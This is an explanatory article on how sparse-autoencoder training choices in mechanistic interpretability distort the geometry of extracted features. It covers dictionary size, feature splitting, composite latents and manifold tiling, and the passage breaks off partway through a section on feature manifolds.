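# How dictionary-learning artifacts distort the geometry of extracted features

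## What does a geometric analysis of extracted features measure?

A neural network that processes text splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network represents each token as a vector of numbers, called the token's activation. Image models have similar vectors for patches of an image. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, the activation passed between layers has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, look for units that are easier to interpret.

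Researchers most often extract features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that learns to rebuild a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. They then study how these directions are arranged, such as which ones lie close together and whether they form clusters, hoping to learn how the network organises its concepts. However, the directions depend on the settings used to train the autoencoder as well as on the network.

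### Features as directions

The whole approach rests on a hypothesis about how networks store information. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the activation is a weighted sum of the features present:

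$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and for most features on most inputs it is zero.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time.

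Their smallest demonstration puts five features into two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.31. That angle is a property of the network, so there can be real geometry to find, although Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to large networks.

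### How a sparse autoencoder produces directions

In a large network nobody knows the $\mathbf{w}_i$ in advance. An SAE estimates them from a great many activations. In the standard form, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer language model, an encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder turns $\mathbf{f}$ back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

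$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two $\mathbf{b}$ vectors are learned offsets. Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ belongs to one latent, which fires when the entry is above zero. A latent that fires adds its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, multiplied by its entry, to the reconstruction. That column, scaled to unit length, is the latent's decoder direction, and the decoder directions make up the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

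Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activation strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. Without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE with this many latents could reconstruct activations from countless dense, meaningless combinations of latents. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

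The L1 penalty is known to pull the strengths of even the correct latents toward zero, because lowering any strength lowers the penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect in a small synthetic model by holding fixed which latents fired and refitting their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5% for an L1 autoencoder and hardly changed for one without the penalty.

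Later designs control L0 more directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) drops the penalty and uses TopK, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest, so L0 is $k$ and the loss is just the reconstruction error. BatchTopK pools the entries of a whole batch of $B$ activations and keeps the largest $kB$, which lets a complicated token use more latents than a simple one. After training, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a latent's firing no longer depends on what else is in the batch. JumpReLU, the method of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. An entry passes unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and becomes zero otherwise, and the loss penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of their strength. This count is a step function with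 no useful gradient, so the training code substitutes a gradient estimate that comes only from entries close to the threshold. The experimenter chooses L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but with L1 and JumpReLU chooses a penalty weight and then measures the resulting L0.

### Why the decoder, and what it leaves out

A latent has two vectors, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that governs when it fires and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that it writes. Most geometric analyses use the column. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the typical reason that the decoder's geometry captures which latents write into similar parts of the activation space.

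A latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ a good deal. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Their decoder directions were close together, but their encoder vectors were further apart, which kept the three from firing on one another's inputs. Bal used a synthetic model with known features to check whether latents whose decoders match a feature also fire when it is present. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring sign. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a badly trained one, 17 of 22 did, and some of these matches had a cosine of nearly 1. Superposition is part of the cause. If the network stores two features in opposite directions,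 one latent matches both when sign is ignored, but it fires for only one of them.

Closeness between decoder directions is evidence about what latents add to the reconstruction, but an analyst has to check separately whether they respond to similar inputs.

### From dictionary to map

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, carried out the best-known analysis of this kind, on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They collected activations from the middle of the model and trained three SAEs on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. (Dead latents still have columns in the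 decoder matrix, so an analysis that takes every column will include them.)

The next step was to scale each decoder column to unit length and compare columns by cosine similarity. For unit vectors this is the dot product:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Templeton and colleagues listed the latents with the highest cosine similarity to a chosen latent and looked at what activated them. They also drew maps with UMAP, an algorithm that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Other groups use a clustering algorithm instead of a map. For instance, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*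 sorts all the decoder directions into 512 or 768 groups that each span a low-dimensional subspace.

Whether a cosine is large depends on the dimension of the space. For two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector points along axis one, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square has the same average, which must be $1/d$. For $d = 2{,}304$, the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021, so a cosine of 0.3 is more than 14 standard deviations from zero.

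The highest similarity expected by chance also depends on the number of comparisons. A dictionary of 32,768 latents, a common size, has about 537 million pairs. Even if all its directions were random, every latent would have a nearest neighbour, typically at a cosine of about 0.09, and the highest cosine between any two latents would be about 0.12.

This baseline is also too narrow, because it assumes that directions could point anywhere. Activations tend to vary much more along some dimensions than others, and decoder directions concentrate in those dimensions. Directions confined to a quarter of the 2,304 dimensions have a chance spread of 0.042, twice as wide. A cosine far above any such baseline shows that the directions are not random, but not whether the pattern comes from the network or from training the SAE.

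### Same activations, different angles

A very small case shows how the training could be responsible. Suppose that activations have just two numbers and that only two ever occur, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Dictionary A contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Dictionary B contains (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), which are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71. Both rebuild both activations perfectly. A makes (1, 1) by adding its two directions together, and B makes it with one latent at strength 1.41. An ordinary ReLU encoder can run either. (In B, the latent for (0, 1) has to stay silent on (1, 1), and an encoder vector of (−1, 1) does the job. B's encoder vectors end up 135 degrees apart while its decoder directions are 45 degrees apart, which is the tilt that Bricken and colleagues saw, in an extreme form.)

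Which dictionary is right depends on which features the network represents. If it represents "animal" along (0, 1) and "dog" along (1, 0), then dogs give (1, 1) because every dog is also an animal, other animals give (0, 1), and A is right. If it instead represents "cat" along (0, 1) and "dog" along (0.71, 0.71), and the two never occur together, the activations are exactly the same but B is right.

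The loss is also the same for both networks. With an L1 penalty, the penalty for reconstructing (1, 1) is $2\lambda$ under A and $1.41\lambda$ under B, so B has the lower loss whichever network produced the data. B also has the lower loss under TopK with $k = 1$, since A needs two latents for (1, 1). With $k = 2$, A, B and many other dictionaries have the same loss, and the random starting weights determine which one training finds. How the later layers use the directions could distinguish the two networks, but, as Bricken and colleagues point out, dictionary learning does not take this as an input.

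Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the angles between an SAE's latents are right. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered the features exactly, so distortion is not inevitable. With L0 set to 5, the SAE learned latents that mixed several features. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so training to reduce the error favored the wrong dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still give no insight into the network.

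*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives a formal condition for the weaker property of consistency. An SAE is nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data yield almost the same dictionary and latent strengths, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Reordering and sign flips don't change the size of any cosine, so a dictionary that met the condition would have reproducible geometry. Nelson and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs are unlikely to meet it. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can reach the same accuracy while different latents fire. Even consistent geometry can be wrong. In the two-number example, an L1 autoencoder that finds the lowest loss returns a cosine of 0.71 on every run, including on the network whose features are perpendicular.

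That last result is created structure, a pattern in the dictionary with no counterpart in the network. Dictionary A, fitted to the cat-and-dog network, makes the opposite error. It hides real structure by showing features that are 45 degrees apart in the network as perpendicular. Both errors are artifacts, but they call for different checks, because an analyst who looks only for false clusters will not notice the relations that the dictionary has lost.

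Researchers have described several effects of SAE training that can cause either error. In feature splitting, several latents in a larger dictionary divide up what one latent covers in a smaller one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary gives way to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general feature's direction, and the general latent stops firing on inputs where the specific one fires. In an illustration from Karvonen and colleagues, a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of such tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%. In feature hedging, an SAE mixes correlated features into one latent because it has too few latents, or too few active ones, to represent them separately. In seed dependence, SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings learn different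 directions because their random starting weights differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training 96 SAEs that differed only in those weights.

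## How does dictionary size change the directions that are compared?

An experimenter chooses the number of latents before training an SAE. A larger dictionary has more directions around a concept, and what each direction represents can also change. This changes the cosines, neighbour lists and clusters, even though the network stays the same.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting after comparing dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents, which together covered the text that had activated the single one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third, whose pattern was not obvious at first, fired on base64 strings that encode ASCII text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.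 In a UMAP plot of all three dictionaries, the base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script and for many other contexts.

Latents for common words split much further. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Latents in a small dictionary also both split and merge to form the latents of a larger one, so the relation between sizes is not a simple tree.

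Bricken and colleagues took the clusters to be real. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if dictionary size were unlimited. On this view, features that lead to similar predictions need similar directions, so the network packs them close together. For example, several features that fire on full stops in different contexts might all lead the network to predict a space and a capital letter. A small dictionary then summarizes each group with one latent, and a larger one shows the group in more detail.

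In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured how common splitting is for a concept with known labels, the first letter of a token. They trained a linear classifier to recognise, for example, tokens that start with L, using only the $k$ most useful latents, and then allowed it $k+1$. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's positives that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If the extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split.

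Chanin and colleagues applied the test to Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, F1 for the letter L jumped when the classifier went from one latent to two. One latent fired on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with capital "L". For the letter N, a second latent made hardly any difference. They chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at cases like L, where a split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. They also found more splits in SAEs with a lower L0, so dictionary size isn't the only setting that affects splitting.

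The test works only for concepts that somebody has labelled. It also misses duplicate latents, which fire on the same inputs, because a duplicate doesn't help the classifier, though it still adds a point to a map.

### Finer versions and new information

Some latents in a larger dictionary carry information that a smaller one lacks, while others are finer versions of latents it already has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called SAE stitching to tell the two kinds apart. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, then inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call the latent novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already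 had the information and the reconstruction now contains it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut. They found each latent's highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE, and classed it as novel if this was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a cosine of only about 0.3. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so most of the novelty comes from the change in size.

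The other 879 latents mostly represent information the smaller SAE already captured. To swap them in, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a cosine above the threshold and replaced each linked group in the smaller SAE with its counterparts from the larger one. This lowered L0 on average, meaning that the larger dictionary represents much the same information with fewer active latents.

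The cosine cutoff that best separated the groups was 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so 0.7 is not a general threshold. An analyst who reuses a threshold from one model on another could misclassify many latents.

The latents also become much more specific. The largest GPT-2 dictionary had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but L0 rose only from 35 to 44. The average latent therefore fired on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and on 0.045% in the largest. Latents from the two dictionaries can't be the same kind of object, and a cosine between two latents in the smallest doesn't mean the same thing as a cosine between two in the largest.

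### Latents made of parts

Leask and colleagues also noticed that some reconstruction latents matched several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which looks more like combining latents than splitting them. Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each pairing, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary for the same reason it favoured dictionary B over dictionary A in the two-number example above.

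It is easy to work out what this does to the geometry. Suppose that the network's six features are all perpendicular and that each composite latent adds its two parts equally. Then the direction for a blue square is

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue square}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two composites that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5, and two that share neither have a cosine of 0. In the small dictionary, all 15 pairs of latents are perpendicular. In the large one, 18 of the 36 pairs have a cosine of 0.5, and every latent has four close neighbours. An analyst would find a grid of related concepts that contains parallelograms, since red square minus red circle equals blue square minus blue circle. However, no two of the network's own features have a cosine of 0.5.

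In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) had earlier used the same idea to explain the clusters that Bricken and colleagues found. Till supposes that the network has separate, nearly perpendicular features for things such as "the", mathematical text and physics text. An SAE can activate fewer latents per token by learning one latent for "the in mathematics" and another for "the in physics". These latents have similar directions because both contain "the". A wider SAE has room for rarer combinations, such as "the in topology" and "the in abstract algebra", which would each contain "the", "mathematics" and the narrower topic.

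If each latent is an equal mix of $n$ perpendicular parts, two latents that share $m$ parts have a cosine of $m/n$. So "the in mathematics" and "the in physics", which share one of their two parts, have a cosine of 1/2, while "the in topology" and "the in abstract algebra", which share two of three, have a cosine of 2/3. On Till's account, neighbouring latents get closer together as the dictionary grows, although the network's features stay perpendicular. Chance explains little of this, because in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions the typical nearest-neighbour cosine would rise only from about 0.11 for 768 random directions to 0.16 for 98,304.

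Latents that represent combinations also leave fewer latents for other features. In Till's smallest example, a network has three features, two of them common and often active together. An SAE with three latents may use one for each common feature and the third for their combination, leaving none for the rare feature. Adding latents doesn't necessarily fix this, since the SAE can use them for combinations in different proportions.

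Composites also make it harder to tell novel latents from reconstruction latents. A latent with $n$ equal perpendicular parts has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each part, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. With a cutoff of 0.7, a latent made of three old parts would count as novel. Some of the 657 may be composites of this kind, but they can't all be, because adding them reduced the error.

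### Taking the directions apart

If latents in large dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with an average of 4 active on each direction.

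Many of these decompositions make sense to a human reader. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction of a latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check this at scale, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

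The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than expected by chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions, though a trained meta-SAE would do somewhat better than this even on random data. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents). When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

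So directions in a large dictionary share parts, and those parts resemble whole latents from a small dictionary. But this doesn't show why they share them. The network might have a separate Einstein feature whose direction lies partly along "scientist" because both features make some of the same words more likely. A meta-SAE would find a "scientist" part in that case too. The evidence for a separate Einstein feature would have to be in the 45% of variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained, but some of that is bound to be approximation error, since the meta-SAE uses only about four parts per latent.

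### Where splitting stops

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt Bricken and colleagues' expectation that an unlimited dictionary would arrive at the network's true features. Dorrell studies optimal solutions to the reconstruction problem with an L1 penalty, setting aside the limits of a real encoder. In such a solution, no latent fires only when some other latent is active. A general "base64" latent therefore can't fire every time a latent for "ASCII in base64" does, even if the network represents both. The SAE has to break up the hierarchy through splitting or absorption. If a large dictionary has no general latent for a concept, that isn't evidence that the network has no general feature for it.

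Dorrell also shows that widening the dictionary keeps refining the categories until every ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a set of activations that point in the same direction and differ only in length. The decoder directions would then be the directions of the training activations, and a dense region on the map would be one where the training text produced many distinct activations. No practical SAE comes near this limit, but it means that the loss does not stop latents from splitting further once they match the network's features.

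Adding latents can lower the loss even when their directions are meaningless. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a distribution of activations on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether the number of features levels off in practice. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Their count is based on each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation strength over a sample:

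$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Ten latents with equal shares give $F = 10$. If one of the ten splits into eight equal latents, $F$ rises to 12.3, although nothing in the network has changed.

They trained small networks, with 64 hidden neurons, on three parity tasks. Each task is to determine whether four particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones, which limits how many meaningful features the network could have. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents at several L1 strengths. The count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 strength was 0.1 or more, but at 0.01 it kept growing across all the sizes they tried. At 10, the penalty was strong enough to suppress the features.

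The plateau is encouraging, but it depends on the penalty, and nobody knows how many features to expect in a language model. It also seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs show more splitting. The two groups were probably measuring different things. Under a weak L1 penalty, spreading one feature's activation over several latents that fire together adds little to the loss, and it raises $F$. Chanin and colleagues counted latents that divide a concept's cases between them, which is a way to keep L0 low. Bereska and colleagues also used the same vector to encode and decode each latent, which makes it harder for latents with similar directions to stay inactive on each other's inputs. Their plateau may not carry over to SAEs with separate encoders.

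### What a larger dictionary does to a comparison

A concept's share of the dictionary depends partly on the training text. The loss is an average over tokens, so a new latent reduces it most when it fires often or corrects a large error. This would explain why "the" gets over a hundred latents. A dense cluster may therefore show that a topic was common in the training text, not that the network represents it in unusual detail.

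Neighbour counts change for the same reason. A base64 latent would have no close relatives in the dictionary of 512 latents, two in the dictionary of 4,096 and many in the dictionary of 16,384. If the number of neighbours is fixed, the subjects they cover can change instead. The ten nearest neighbours of a San Francisco latent could all be about San Francisco in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has eleven such latents, but in the smallest dictionary they would have to include other subjects. Adding directions unevenly also changes how the variance of the whole set divides among dimensions (its spectrum).

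Dictionary size can also affect measurements of individual latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores individual decoder vectors for their role in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a language model. Fewer latents passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary of 32,768 latents, than in Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384. One proposed explanation is that the larger dictionary divides a concept among several latents, each with a weaker signal. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from dictionary size.

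Karvonen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained SAEs of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same network, Gemma-2-2b, with the same data. For all seven SAE designs in SAEBench, larger dictionaries generally scored better on two measures. The first is how well a language model uses a short description of a latent to predict which texts activate it. The second is how well the network still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the network's activations.

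Scores for how cleanly an SAE isolates a concept mostly got worse as dictionaries grew. One test starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The experimenter switches off a fixed number of latents related to gender, 20 in the main results, and checks whether the classifier now relies on profession. For most SAE designs, this worked less well in larger dictionaries, as one would expect if gender were spread over more latents. Absorption also got worse. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and specific latents at the same time. As its dictionary grew, it generally improved on the gender test and had only slightly more absorption.

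Karvonen and colleagues found similar trends in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, and suspect that splitting is a main cause. However, they trained all their own SAEs on the same amount of text, regardless of size. Each latent in a wide dictionary fires on fewer tokens and so has fewer training examples, which could account for some of the decline.

### Real subcategories or recombined parts?

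A split can also reflect a real difference in the network. Bricken and colleagues' best evidence for this is that split latents affect predictions differently. The general latent for "the" in mathematical text makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while the machine-learning version favours "dataset" and "classifier", and the abstract algebra version favours "quotient" and "subgroup". The base64 latent for digits makes another digit unlikely next, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. Dictionary learning doesn't use the network's predictions, so these differences must come from the network.

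Till's account can explain much of this, though. If the latent for "the in machine learning" is the sum of a "the" direction and a "machine learning" direction, the second direction can make "dataset" more likely by itself. In a one-layer model, the step from these activations to the predictions is close to linear, so the effects of the two directions roughly add. The different predictions show that the network distinguishes machine learning from algebra, but not that it has a dedicated feature for "the" in each.

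Till proposes checking the arithmetic. An analyst would look for latents that represent the parts separately, perhaps in another SAE, and test whether the direction for "the in mathematics" is close to a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematics". If this held for many groups, it would suggest that splitting is an artifact. A real subcategory should leave something over that the parts can't account for. The analyst could then add or remove just this leftover in the network's activations. If the predictions for that subcategory changed in a specific way, and more than they do for a random vector of the same length, the split would have a good claim to be real. (A leftover can also appear when a concept needs more than one dimension, because then no single direction covers it.)

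*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise concludes that splitting calls for a causal test of whether the latents have distinct roles, but the measure has to be chosen carefully. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, since two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. In their model of a pure split, several latents share one decoder direction and divide the original latent's inputs between them, so each pair has a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. On a map of decoder directions, these latents would look like a very tight cluster even though they all have the same direction.

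They also define the causal similarity of two latents by comparing how the network's output changes when each one is removed. If the rest of the network is linear, with matrix $J$, this is a product:

$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(J\mathbf{d}_j, J\mathbf{d}_k)$$

The first factor in causal similarity is activation similarity, which is zero for latents that never fire together. A pure split therefore gets a causal similarity of zero, even though its latents all have exactly the same effect on the output. For split latents, it makes more sense to use the second factor alone, because it compares the effects of the two directions regardless of when they fire.

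*C²R* (2026) comes close to treating similar decoder directions as a sign of redundancy. It adds a training penalty that encourages latents to merge, and applies it most strongly to pairs with similar directions, on the grounds that redundant latents usually have them. This may well reduce splitting. But real subcategories with similar effects would also have similar directions, so we can't use a dictionary trained this way to find out whether the network has those subcategories.

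Till suggests penalising closeness for a different purpose, to see whether reconstruction suffers. If the network's features lie close together, forcing the latents apart should greatly increase the error. One reader of the post tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at almost the same L0. This suggests much of the closeness in an ordinary dictionary isn't needed to reconstruct the activations. But this was a single informal run, and as with dictionary A and the cat-and-dog network, good reconstruction can't show that the more perpendicular dictionary is the right one.

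## What happens when a concept needs more than one dimension?

So far each feature has had one direction and varied only in strength, but some concepts don't fit that description. Days of the week, colours and temperatures take many values in some order, and a network can store those values along a curve or surface of activations, which researchers call a manifold. A latent still has only one direction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a manifold. It can arrange them in very different ways, and the cosines between them then differ a lot for the same manifold.

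### Covering a circle

Suppose a network represents a concept as a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time. The latent contributes a non-negative multiple of its decoder direction. If the activation lies at an angle $\theta$ from that direction, the best multiple is $\cos\theta$, which leaves an error of $\sin\theta$. To keep the error at or below 0.1, every point on the circle must lie within 5.74 degrees of some decoder direction. Each latent then covers an arc of 11.48 degrees, so covering the circle takes 32 latents. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring decoder directions are 11.25 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

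| Largest error allowed | Latents needed | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 63 | 0.995 |

If two latents can be active at once, the SAE can rebuild the circle exactly with far fewer latents in total. Two perpendicular vectors span the circle's plane, but because strengths can't be negative, the SAE also needs a latent for the opposite of each, which makes four. The cosine between any two of these four is either 0 or −1.

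An analyst might therefore find a ring of 32 latents with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between neighbours, or four latents with no close neighbours. The order of the ring comes from the network, but the similarity between neighbours depends on how many latents the SAE uses to cover the circle. This "tiling" of a manifold resembles the splitting of a category like base64 text, except that a circle has no natural places to divide it.

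### When extra directions pay off

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this count. Take a feature that occupies a subspace of $m$ dimensions, with activations of length $t$. The SAE may use at most $k$ latents at a time for this feature, and the error may not exceed $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is smaller than $m$, the number of directions $N$ must satisfy

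$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. Once $k$ reaches $m$, a basis of $m$ directions is enough for zero error. For the circle with one latent at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the count, as in the table. For a sphere in three dimensions the exponent is 2, and halving the error quadruples the count. (Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative strengths, so one direction can serve two opposite arcs. By their count the circle takes 16 directions at an error of 0.1.)

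The bound relies on the strong assumption that the feature's values fill a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace. Seven fixed vectors for the seven weekdays don't do that, and seven latents could reconstruct them perfectly. The limit $k$ also applies to a single feature, and an SAE with an L0 of 100 can often use several latents for one feature.

Their other result covers an SAE that has enough latents for a full basis of the subspace but is trained with an L1 penalty. They assume that the activations are spread evenly over the sphere and that the latent strengths are optimal for each input. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt{m}$, adding any further direction within the subspace lowers the average loss, even though the basis already spans it.

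The cause is the shrinkage that Bal measured. With the penalty, the best strengths fall short by $\lambda$ along each basis vector. In the plane, a new direction halfway between the two basis vectors has a dot product of $1.41\lambda$ with the part of the point left unreconstructed, so using it reduces the error term faster than it increases the penalty, which grows by $\lambda$ per unit of strength. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and Dalili and Mahdavi's loss, which halves the squared error, adding this direction lowers the loss for the point halfway between the basis vectors on the unit circle from 0.131 to 0.095. An L1 penalty favours dictionary B in the two-number example for much the same reason.

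Dalili and Mahdavi claim this result only for L1, not for TopK. In one experiment, they tested TopK on synthetic activations built from 256 features with 1 to 16 dimensions each, with four features active at a time. With an L0 of 64, TopK used about two latents per dimension (8.1 for a four-dimensional feature and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one). With an L0 of 32, the four-dimensional features still took about 8 latents, but the 16-dimensional ones took 647, and the SAE explained only 47% of the variance in their subspaces, down from 93%. The 647 may be inflated because it can include latents that belong mainly to other features but overlap with the subspace. Still, TopK seems to have learned something close to a basis when L0 was high enough.

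### Varying the strength of a feature

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on toy manifolds and found that the latents tiled the manifolds, as expected. On a unit circle, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, it could keep falling until the SAE had at least 10,000 latents.

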